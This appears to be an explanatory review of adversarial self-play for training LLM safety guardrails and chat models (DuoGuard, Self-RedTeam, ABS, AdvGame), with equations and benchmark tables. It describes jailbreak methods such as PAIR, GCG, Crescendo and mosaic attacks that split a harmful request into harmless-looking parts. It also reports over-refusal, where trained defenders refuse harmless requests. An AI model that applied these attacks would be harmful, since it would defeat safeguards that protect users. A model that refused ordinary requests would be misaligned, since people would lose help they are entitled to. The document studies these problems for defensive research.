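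$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_w)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\phi(\tilde{x}_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}_l)}\right)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the generator, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of it, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the generator makes the preferred candidate more likely, relative to the reference, than the other one.

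A round takes a lot of computing time. Deng and colleagues needed about 48 hours to generate candidates, 16 to train the generator and 10 to train the classifier, on hardware comparable to a cluster of Nvidia H100 processors.

### What an ideal generator would write

Deng and colleagues describe the game with a min-max objective:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

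Here $x$ is a seed, $y$ its label and $\tilde{x}$ the new text. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$, and its loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 3.0 to about 5%. The generator is trained to raise this loss and the classifier is trained to lower it.

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from the reference. It penalizes the generator for writing texts that the reference would rarely write, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

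For a fixed classifier, the generator's best strategy has an exact formula. Take one seed and write $\ell(\tilde{x})$ for the classifier's loss on a text. The generator maximizes

$$\sum_{\tilde{x}} p(\tilde{x})\,\ell(\tilde{x}) - \beta\sum_{\tilde{x}} p(\tilde{x})\log\frac{p(\tilde{x})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})}$$

Now define a candidate solution

$$p^*(\tilde{x}) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})\,e^{\ell(\tilde{x})/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tilde{x}} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x})\,e^{\ell(\tilde{x})/\beta}$$

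where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in terms of $p^*$ turns the generator's objective into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The generator can't change the first term. The second term is never positive and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best strategy. The ideal generator therefore multiplies the reference probability of each text by $e^{\ell/\beta}$, which is larger for texts that the classifier handles badly.

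An invented example shows what this could do if the generator were free to choose its language. Suppose the reference model writes English 99% of the time and Yoruba 1%, and the classifier's loss is 0.1 on every English text and 3.0 on every Yoruba one. At $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.99 \times e^{0.1} \approx 1.094$ for English and $0.01 \times e^{3} \approx 0.201$ for Yoruba. Yoruba's share is then $0.201/(1.094 + 0.201)$, or about 16%.

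| $\beta$ | Yoruba's share of the texts | Classifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 2.33 |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | 3.0 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the generator behaves like the reference, and the classifier trains on ordinary synthetic data. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the generator writes only the worst texts available, as in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Values in between mix the two.

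The balance changes as the classifier learns. If training cuts its Yoruba loss from 3.0 to 0.5, Yoruba's share at $\beta = 0.5$ drops from 77% to about 2%. The ideal generator would then target another weakness. This is the incentive argument for self-play, applied to languages.

But if the reference never produces Yoruba, the language's share stays at zero whatever the loss, because the formula multiplies the loss factor by zero. Real language models give almost any text a tiny probability, but this helps little in practice. If the reference produced Yoruba once in a billion texts, the ideal share at $\beta = 0.5$ would still be about one in three million. A training run that samples eight candidates per seed would probably never produce a Yoruba text to learn from.

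DuoGuard avoids part of this problem by naming the target language in the instructions. The formula then applies within each language, and the mix of languages depends on what the researchers request and how often the classifier fails. However, requesting a language such as Yoruba more often doesn't make the generator better at writing it.

DPO training only approximates the formula's objective. The objective gives a text a higher reward the more wrong the classifier is about it, but the training pairs record only whether the classifier was wrong, so a candidate that barely fooled the classifier counts as much as one that fooled it completely.

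### What the convergence proof covers

Deng and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating training converges to it under certain conditions. Self-RedTeam has no convergence proof, so proving convergence here would be a contribution.

The proof treats each player as a table of freely adjustable probabilities. The objective is then concave in the generator's probabilities and convex in the classifier's, so a theorem by John von Neumann guarantees an equilibrium. To prove convergence, Deng and colleagues suppose that each player repeatedly switches to its exact best response. If $\beta$ is large enough, each pair of switches brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, so the players converge exponentially fast to a single equilibrium.

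The proof is therefore about distributions, not network weights. The objective isn't convex in a neural network's weights, and a few hours of training won't find an exact best response.

"Large enough" also turns out to be very demanding. The proof requires

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that the classifier may give to either label, so it is at most 1/2. The generator must produce every possible text with a probability of at least $\alpha$, averaged over the seeds, so with $N$ possible texts $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/N$. The constant $\delta$ is a lower bound on $Z$, and the allowed range of the classifier's probabilities implies that $\delta\gamma^{1/\beta}$ is at most 1. Together these limits mean that $\beta$ must be more than $8N$.

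Even for the 1,296 versions of a sentence that four word swaps allow, the proof requires $\beta$ to exceed 10,000. With $\beta$ that large, the generator in the Yoruba example would write Yoruba 1.0% of the time, the same as the reference. The proof therefore guarantees convergence only where the generator barely responds to the classifier. Deng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their experiments, far below the range this proof covers, though a tighter proof might allow a smaller $\beta$.

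At equilibrium, the classifier is as accurate as possible on the generator's texts, assuming that the labels are right, but it can still make mistakes. Its probabilities match how often each text comes from a safe or an unsafe seed. If the generator writes the same ambiguous sentence equally often for both, the classifier gives it a 50% chance of being unsafe.

### How DuoGuard scored

Deng and colleagues collected about 2.1 million labelled examples from public datasets. English made up 81.4%, French 8.9%, Spanish 5.2% and German 4.5%. They removed duplicates and anything that overlapped with the test sets. They also included harmless medical and legal questions so that the classifier wouldn't just react to alarming words.

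Across six benchmarks in all four languages, DuoGuard averaged an F1 score of 74.9 out of 100 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other languages. The 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard3, Meta's guardrail, averaged about 45 in every language. Google's ShieldGemma, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 43.1 in English and about 37 in the others.

The larger LlamaGuard3, with 8 billion parameters, was a stronger competitor. Its average was 63.4 in English and 61.3 in German, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks:

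| Benchmark | DuoGuard, English | LlamaGuard3 8B, English | DuoGuard, German | LlamaGuard3 8B, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 75.8 | 82.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 78.5 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 87.3 | 50.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 60.4 | 37.8 |

DuoGuard lost on XSTest and OpenAI Moderation in both languages. It won clearly on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but its seed data included the training portions of both. Although the test examples were new to it, it had probably learned which content those datasets label unsafe. Without RTP-LX, its average lead falls from 11.5 points to 5.2 in English and from 10.6 to 5.3 in German.

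DuoGuard did poorly on XSafety, scoring 48.5 in English, its worst result in the table, and 60.4 in German. The small LlamaGuard3, which did badly almost everywhere else, beat it in both languages, with 62.3 in English and 61.4 in German.

DuoGuard also took about 16 milliseconds per input, compared with 59 for the larger LlamaGuard3. This speed matters to an operator who wants to check every message.

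Deng and colleagues used the synthetic data to train another classifier, built on the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the small LlamaGuard3. The new classifier averaged 75.7 in English and between 71.3 and 74.4 in the other languages. A new model could thus benefit from the data without playing the game itself, as with the prompts that Yun and colleagues saved from their attacker.

### Where the improvement came from

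Before any synthetic data was added, the classifier did best in English and worse in the languages with fewer seeds. The first round of synthetic data greatly improved its performance in the other three languages, especially Spanish and German. After the second round, Spanish and German had caught up with French, and all three were closer to English.

The synthetic data in the first round was 13% English, 27% French, 35% German and 24% Spanish. If the researchers requested equal numbers of candidates in each language, the German ones fooled the classifier about 2.7 times as often as the English ones. The mix also depends on how many candidates they requested in each language, so it doesn't directly measure the classifier's weaknesses.

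In DuoGuard's algorithm, the generator writes its first candidates before its training against the classifier begins. The first-round gains must therefore come from having more non-English text, or from keeping the texts that the classifier got wrong. The generator's adaptation to the classifier could have contributed only from the second round onwards.

Real data in another language also helped considerably. In a separate experiment without synthetic data, Deng and colleagues trained one classifier on the English seeds and another on the English and French seeds, then tested both on translations of OpenAI Moderation. Adding French raised the French score from 51.3 to 65.2, and it also raised the Spanish score by 7.4 points and the German score by 12.9.

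This suggests that some of what the classifier learned in French carried over to Spanish and German. However, the French data differed from the English data in more than language. It included large collections of hate speech, which might have helped in any language. Training on French translations of the existing English seeds would have separated the effect of adding French from the effect of adding more hate speech examples.

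Adding the Spanish and German seeds improved the scores in those two languages but slightly lowered overall performance. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller share of English and French in the mix.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a control trained on plain translations of the seeds. This control would involve translating English seeds into French, Spanish and German until each language had as much new data as the generator supplied, then training the same classifier on the result. If that classifier did as well as DuoGuard, the benefit would come from having more text in each language, and developers could do without a generator. A second control could select the generator's candidates at random, to test whether choosing the misclassified ones matters.

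Without these controls, DuoGuard is good evidence that synthetic data can narrow the gap between languages, but weak evidence that the game causes the narrowing. Other researchers may be able to run them, since Hugging Face's *DuoGuard* page now lists both the seed data and the first round of synthetic data.

### An outside test against translated data

The closest existing comparison comes from *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025). Bansal and Mishra's larger classifier is about the same size as DuoGuard, but they trained it without a generator, on roughly 30,000 labelled English examples and their translations into 12 languages. They then tested it, DuoGuard and LlamaGuard3 on six other safety benchmarks and machine translations of them.

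| Classifier | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 73.2 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 74.1 |
| CREST, larger version | 86.4 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.6 |

LlamaGuard3 scored between 82 and 85 in the three non-English languages, beating DuoGuard here although DuoGuard had done better on average in the tests by Deng and colleagues. The ranking evidently depends a great deal on the choice of benchmarks. Bansal and Mishra were also testing their own model, which used a different base model and different training data, so the table can't show whether translation is better than a generator.

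DuoGuard's deficit was 13 points in English and 9 to 12 points in the other languages, so its weakness on these benchmarks doesn't seem to come from handling several languages. It did at least as well in French, German and Spanish as in English, which is what Deng and colleagues wanted from the synthetic data. CREST was almost as even across the four languages with translated data alone, even though its training included no French.

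One result that does favour DuoGuard's approach is its score of 76.6 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, the highest of the seven classifiers tested. The benchmark contains culturally specific examples that people wrote rather than translated. The larger CREST model scored 56.8, and Bansal and Mishra take their classifiers' weaker results there as a sign of the limits of translated data. Asking a generator for prompts that suit local speakers might help with such cases, but DuoGuard's many hate-speech seeds could also explain its score.

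DuoGuard scores lower on newer tests. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, lists three F1 scores for a DuoGuard model with 1.5 billion parameters, the highest of which is 0.46 (46 on the scale used here). Small guardrails have also improved since DuoGuard came out. A multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) with 0.8 billion parameters averages 83.1 across 17 languages when judging chatbot responses.

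### Four languages with plenty of text

DuoGuard's non-English tests are mostly translated from English. Deng and colleagues translated four of the six benchmarks themselves, and XSafety was also built from English data. Such tests can show whether a classifier still recognizes an English-style request in German, but they contain few of the insults, euphemisms and local topics that a generator is supposed to add.

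A classifier might also have the same average F1 in two languages but make its mistakes on different questions in each, so somebody could get past it by switching language. *MrGuard* (2025) measures how often a guardrail gives the same label to equivalent prompts in English and another language. The DuoGuard experiments don't report such a measure.

The bigger limitation is the choice of languages. French, German and Spanish have far less labelled safety data than English, but they have plenty of ordinary text, and both of DuoGuard's models had been trained on it. The experiments therefore test whether a generator can supply missing safety data in languages the models can already handle, not in low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Javanese.

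Deng and colleagues expect the method to extend to many more languages because Qwen2.5, the base model of their classifier, supports more than 29. That support helps the classifier read examples in those languages. But the generator is a different model, and it would have to write convincing prompts in each new language, while its original version would have to judge whether those prompts were harmful.

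## The case that the game can settle without making the defender robust

Supporters of self-play assume that the game pushes the defender towards being both safe and useful. Critics doubt this for two reasons. The rules may fail to push a defender away from refusing everything, and using one set of weights for both roles may weaken the attacker, which leaves the defender with less to learn from. The criticism is mainly about chat models, particularly Self-RedTeam. DuoGuard largely avoids these problems because it trains two separate models and its seeds include texts labelled safe.

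### Two different defenders with the same score

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues analyse the game behind Self-RedTeam's equilibrium theorem. An unsafe response scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and helpful answer can score more than 0. Suppose that the attacker has only two prompts to choose from:

| Prompt | Defender refuses | Defender helps |
|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a fraud | 0 | −1 |
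| A question about killing a computer process | 0 | +1 |

The attacker minimizes the score, so it always sends the fraud request. One possible defender refuses both prompts. Another, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, refuses the fraud request and would answer the computing question. Both are in equilibrium with this attacker, because no defender can score above 0 on the fraud request and the attacker can't push either of these two below 0.

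The oracle is far more useful, but the attacker never sends the prompt that would reveal the difference. Both defenders behave identically in the game and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the oracle.

More generally, refusing everything is a best response only when the attacker sticks to prompts with no safe answer that scores above 0. La Malfa and colleagues consider that behavior plausible for an attacker that starts out adversarial and changes little. They also prove that if the attacker moves a share $\delta$ of its probability to other prompts, any defender's average score changes by at most $2\delta$. With 5% moved, a defender could gain at most 0.1 by learning to be helpful.

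### What harmless prompts fix

In Self-RedTeam's training, unlike in this game, the attacker can't keep harmless prompts out of play, because half of the seeds are harmless and half of those go straight to the defender. Under the illustrative rewards used earlier, a defender that refuses everything earns 4 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, or 3 on average. A defender that tells them apart averages 4, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

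The always-refuse result therefore shows a gap in the theorem more than a flaw in the training method. Liu and colleagues nearly concede this in their appendix, where the rules for the defender include not refusing harmless queries. But the defender's usefulness then comes from that rule and the choice of seeds rather than from the equilibrium itself.

The refusal reward is also crude because it checks only whether the defender refused, so a useless answer to a harmless question earns as much as a good one. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the game alone, it still answered 97.1% of XSTest's harmless questions, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Without the private reasoning the win rate was 37.7%, so the reasoning seems to be largely responsible for the drop. Nothing in the game corrected the problem, so the method needs the added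 fine-tuning.

Harmless seeds don't reliably prevent over-refusal either. The Llama model trained without private reasoning also had harmless seeds, but it refused almost half of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking harmless requests. Researchers at Meta, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam from the public code. It complied with 72.8% of such requests, down from 98.8% before training. Liu and colleagues measured 93.6% for their version, so the Meta version may have lacked the added fine-tuning.

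### Two roles pulling on one set of weights

The other criticism concerns how training changes the weights. Write $a$ for the attacker's prompt, $d$ for the defender's response, $r$ for the defender's score and $\pi_\theta$ for the model that writes both texts. La Malfa and colleagues add the two roles' updates together:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(a,d)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d\mid a)\;-\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big)\Big]$$

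Moving the weights along each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the corresponding text more likely. When the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the safe response more likely and the failed attack less likely. When the attack works, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the unsafe response less likely and the attack more likely.

These are sensible lessons for each role taken separately, and two separate models would learn the same ones. The trouble is that here both lessons change the same numbers. Let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the attacker's and defender's gradients, each counting only that role's own text. If training moves the shared weights by a small step $\eta g_D$ to improve the defence, the change in how well the attacker writes is roughly

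$$\eta\; g_A \cdot g_D$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, this number is negative, and improving the defence weakens the attacker. The defender then wins more often partly because the attacks are weaker. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to end up in a "stagnant middle ground", where the defender can already handle the attacks.

If the two gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, each role makes $1 + c$ times the progress it would have made alone. With a cosine of −0.6, each role makes 40% of that progress, and with a cosine of −1 it makes none.

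The equation doesn't determine how large the conflict is. The two roles also receive different instructions, and a large network can learn to behave quite differently under each. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether sharing weights does real damage.

The Meta researchers also object to sharing for a reason unrelated to gradients. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to use as the defender.

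### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a fix called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). It freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each role. Training the attacker therefore can't overwrite what the defender has learned, and both roles share one copy of the original model. The adapters use LoRA, a standard method that leaves a large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, a rank-32 correction needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

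La Malfa and colleagues used the same seeds, instructions and judge as Self-RedTeam. The table gives attack success rates for three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Self-RedTeam | ABS | DAN: before | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 67.7% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 61.3% | 42.3% | 38.3% |
| 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 64.7% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

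ABS beat Self-RedTeam in all seven safety comparisons on the smallest model. Results were mixed on the 7-billion-parameter model, and Self-RedTeam won five of the seven comparisons on the largest. ABS better preserved the smallest model's ordinary abilities. That model's average score on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 73.8% with ABS, compared with 67.1% with Self-RedTeam.

Self-RedTeam, which uses shared-weight self-play, also looks much weaker here than in its own paper. For the smallest model, Liu and colleagues reported a drop of about 33 points on WildJailbreak, compared with about 6 in this table.

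ABS training sometimes collapses. One 7-billion-parameter run was fine after 50 steps, but after 100 steps its attack success rate on DAN was 100%, and it complied with only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless questions. La Malfa and colleagues say that collapsed models typically print strings of exclamation marks.

The evidence about attackers is more favourable. La Malfa and colleagues gave each trained attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the target gave substantial harmful help. Against the same untrained Qwen models, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for the ABS attackers.

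In a further test, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. ABS attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time at the two model sizes, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both. This comparison is harder to interpret because both players differ, so the gap could come from stronger ABS attackers, weaker Self-RedTeam defenders, or both.

The separately trained attackers were stronger, but it isn't clear that separation was the reason. ABS also replaced full training with adapters and used different learning rates. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, Self-RedTeam's smallest attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack. The ABS attacks at that size were also about four times as long as Self-RedTeam's. A cleaner test would be to train two separate full-sized models and keep all of Self-RedTeam's other settings.

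The stronger attackers didn't consistently produce stronger defenders, either. If a weak attacker were the main limit on Self-RedTeam, ABS should have kept its lead on the larger models, but it didn't.

### How much the roles interfere

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) measured the gradient conflict directly. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques from the Self-RedTeam team are co-authors, so people from both sides of the argument support the result.

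They had an untrained Qwen model with 35 billion parameters play both roles, and calculated each role's gradient for every conversation. On harmful requests, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.010. The cosine was negative in 66% of these conversations, compared with about 50% expected if the gradients were unrelated, so the conflict is very unlikely to be due to chance. But by the formula above, a cosine this small leaves each role with 99% of the progress it would have made alone.

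Two further checks support the idea that the opposing rewards cause the conflict. When the researchers removed the rewards and made each role's text more likely, the average cosine became positive, at +0.059. When they paired the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another, the conflict disappeared. Most attacker-defender pairs in a training batch come from different conversations, so adding up their gradients shouldn't magnify the conflict.

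The size of the cosine depends on how the judge gives out rewards. It was −0.010 with a reward that spreads credit over several turns of a conversation, and −0.057 with a reward based only on the final verdict. The second value is probably more relevant to Self-RedTeam, which scores each exchange once. At that value, each role would keep about 94% of its progress.

The measured effect is small for one that was supposed to stall training. The conflict might grow as a shared model becomes more specialized, and this measurement couldn't detect that because the model playing both roles was untrained. For now, the theoretical argument for separate weights looks stronger than the measured effect, and the weakness of Self-RedTeam's attackers probably also has other causes.

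### Why an attacker might settle for gibberish

AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, goes further than ABS by using two complete models and dropping the zero-sum rule.

The Meta researchers object to that rule because it makes the attacker's task too easy. If a prompt confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the response neither helps the user nor properly declines a harmful request. The defender therefore loses reward, and under a zero-sum rule the attacker gains the same amount. Confusing the defender may be much easier than getting it to explain how to commit fraud. The defender would then spend its training learning to avoid gibberish, which does little to make it safer.

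How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge labels gibberish. If the label is "harmless, not a refusal", then under the illustrative rewards an attacker earns 1 for provoking gibberish with a harmful prompt, compared with −1 for a refusal and 5 for harmful help. With a harmless prompt it would get −1, because the defender would receive full credit for not refusing. The attacker would therefore gain less from gibberish than from harmful help, so the objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam than against a zero-sum game whose judge also marks the quality of answers.

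In AdvGame, the defender should comply when the attacker's prompt comes from a harmless seed, and deflect when it comes from a harmful one by offering safe information on a related subject. The game rewards the attacker for getting the opposite response. A gibberish reply neither complies nor deflects, so it no longer helps the attacker. A prompt that changes the meaning of its seed loses to any prompt that keeps it.

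Another difference is that the judge compares two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each. The researchers argue that scores are easier for a model to exploit than comparisons, because there is no correct value to check them against and the judge may not apply its scale consistently. Each player learns from the winning and losing examples through DPO, which DuoGuard uses for its generator. To make training steadier, copies of the two models with moving averages of their weights generate the examples, so a single bad update has less influence on the next batch.

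### How AdvGame compares with Self-RedTeam

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, here combined with ready-made jailbreaks.

| Test | Qwen: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
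| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |

AdvGame did better in every comparison except DAN on Llama. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality on difficult prompts, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 with AdvGame and fell to 52.2 with Self-RedTeam. Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 41.0 with AdvGame and fell to 13.6 with the Meta team's version of Self-RedTeam.

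AdvGame didn't solve over-refusal. Its Llama model complied with only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, slightly fewer than the Self-RedTeam version did, although it did better on XSTest.

The researchers also attacked the models with methods that adapt to the target. PAIR uses a language model to revise a jailbreak after each failure. It succeeded against the Qwen model 37.2% of the time after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2% after AdvGame training. GCG searches for strings of characters that needn't make sense to a reader. AdvGame had no advantage against it, as GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time after AdvGame training and 23.4% after Self-RedTeam training. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender had no practice against such strings.

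The comparison is uneven. AdvGame used a judge with 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama, whereas Self-RedTeam's judge has 7 billion. AdvGame's runs could each take up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, or 768 processor-hours, whereas Self-RedTeam's needed roughly 8 to 16.

The Meta team also removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, which says more about where the improvement came from. These are attack success rates for Qwen:

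| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO with scores instead of DPO with preferences | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |

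Training the attacker helped, and on WildJailbreak it halved the attack success rate. But leaving the attacker untrained hurt results less than changing the judge or dropping the moving average. Even with an untrained attacker, AdvGame beat Self-RedTeam on all three tests. The untrained attacker still writes new prompts throughout training, so this isn't a test of training on fixed data. The results do suggest that much of AdvGame's success comes from better judging and steadier training, and less from an attacker that keeps improving.

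The GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, since both learn from scores. It still has separate models and the non-zero-sum reward, yet it was only about two points better on HarmBench and five on DAN. The difference on WildJailbreak is bigger, at 19 points, though the larger judge and longer training could explain some of it.

### A best response to every prompt

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) aim for subgame perfect equilibrium. This stricter kind of equilibrium requires a best response to every prompt, which would close the gap in Self-RedTeam's theorem.

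The safety proof requires every prompt to have a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. A defender playing a best response gives positive probability only to the highest-scoring responses, which must score at least as much as the fallback. Unsafe responses score below 0, so this defender never produces one.

This kind of equilibrium also rules out the defender that refuses everything, which leaves only the oracle. In the two-prompt game, refusing the computing question scores 0 and answering it scores 1, so refusing isn't a best response to that question, even though the attacker never sends it.

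Training can't check every prompt, however. Wen and colleagues alternate between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender. The defender still learns only from the prompts that the current attacker writes. The stricter equilibrium is a better goal, but the procedure has no special means of reaching it.

MAGIC's reward may have a loophole too. It uses the original seed, not the rewritten prompt, to determine whether the defender should have refused, and the attacker gets no reward for staying faithful to the seed. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a truly harmless question, the defender loses reward for answering it. Enough examples like this would teach the defender to refuse harmless questions.

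AdvGame's theory also requires a best response to each prompt, but its penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this a weaker guarantee of safety. As with DuoGuard's ideal generator, the best strategy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. An unsafe response becomes less likely, but its probability never reaches zero.

Other projects change which attacks the defender practises on. A defender that trains only against the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones, and the attacker can then go back to them. Safety Self-Play, the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, stores past failures and replays them during training. For AdvGRPO, their alternating method, Bullwinkel and colleagues simply stop training early so that the defender doesn't overfit to an attacker whose attacks have become too narrow. This is sensible, but it is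 hard to reconcile with the hope that the game will make the defender safe if it runs for long enough.

### Harm assembled from innocuous parts

All of these equilibrium results treat a prompt and its response as a complete game, but people usually talk to chatbots over several turns. In a mosaic attack, someone splits a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. A fraudster might ask for a polite letter template in one message and the usual layout of bank letters in another. A defender could give a best response to each message taken alone and still help with the fraud.

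In the October paper, La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender which sees only the latest message can't always be both safe and useful. The same message may complete a harmful plan in one conversation and be an ordinary question in another. The defender can't tell which conversation it is in, so it risks either helping with the plan or refusing the ordinary question. Letting it see a fixed number of previous messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that distinguishes the two conversations may have come earlier.

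The proposed solution is a "watchman", a running record of whatever earlier information matters for safety. If the record always shows when an answer would be unsafe, then under certain assumptions the defender can avoid every failure and still be helpful. If it instead misses an unsafe situation with probability at most $\delta$ on each turn, the chance of failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. A 1% miss rate therefore allows up to a 10% chance of failure over ten turns.

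The always-refuse problem returns when the game contains only harmful conversations, because refusing every message is then an equilibrium strategy. La Malfa and colleagues therefore propose treating safety as a requirement and looking for the most helpful defender among those that never fail it.

Their experiments use ABS adapters rather than an exact watchman, trained on conversations of several turns with three larger models. On harmful requests held out from training, the defender's adapter reduced attack success from 17.0% to 7.7% for Qwen, from 63.0% to 48.5% for Gemma and from 7.5% to 4.6% for DeepSeek. Qwen's adapter also helped against a trained attacker, which succeeded 23.5% of the time against the original model and 10.9% against the trained defender in a separate test on two public sets of requests.

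One of those sets, AdvBench, is a weaker test than the main text suggests. It is described there as outside the training distribution, but according to the appendix, 475 of its 520 harmful goals were in the training pool. On WildJailbreak, which had no such overlap, attack success fell from 15.4% to 7.3% for Qwen and from 42.1% to 36.2% for Gemma, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. For Gemma, refusals of harmless requests rose by more percentage points than attack success fell.

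La Malfa and colleagues also tried Crescendo, an attack that starts with mild requests and gradually escalates. The defenders had never trained against it. Crescendo's success rate fell from 73% to 61% against Gemma. The changes for Qwen, from 28% to 27%, and DeepSeek, from 6.5% to 5.8%, were too small to distinguish from chance.

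## Two accounts of whether safety behaviour carries across languages

When Deng and colleagues added French data to DuoGuard's training, the classifier's Spanish and German scores also rose. Researchers have looked inside chat models given the same request in different languages to learn why safety training might spread like this, and why it sometimes might not. Most of these models are small open ones from 2024 and 2025.

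One account from this work is that languages share an internal representation of harm and refusal, so training in one language carries over to the others. The other is that a model can understand a harmful request in a poorly covered language but still not refuse it.

### What a refusal direction is

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look at where the points for different kinds of prompt lie.

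To find a refusal direction, they record the activations for a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $N$, at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. The result is an arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

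In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and the model refuses when the first number is above 4.

| Language | Average harmful prompt | Average harmless prompt | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| German | (6, 7) | (2, 7) | (4, 0) |
| A poorly covered language | (3, 9) | (2, 9) | (1, 0) |

The second number distinguishes the languages and is unrelated to refusal. All three arrows point in the same direction, but the third language's arrow is short and its average harmful prompt stays below 4, so the model complies.

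Researchers can test whether a direction matters by removing it from the model's activations:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h)$$

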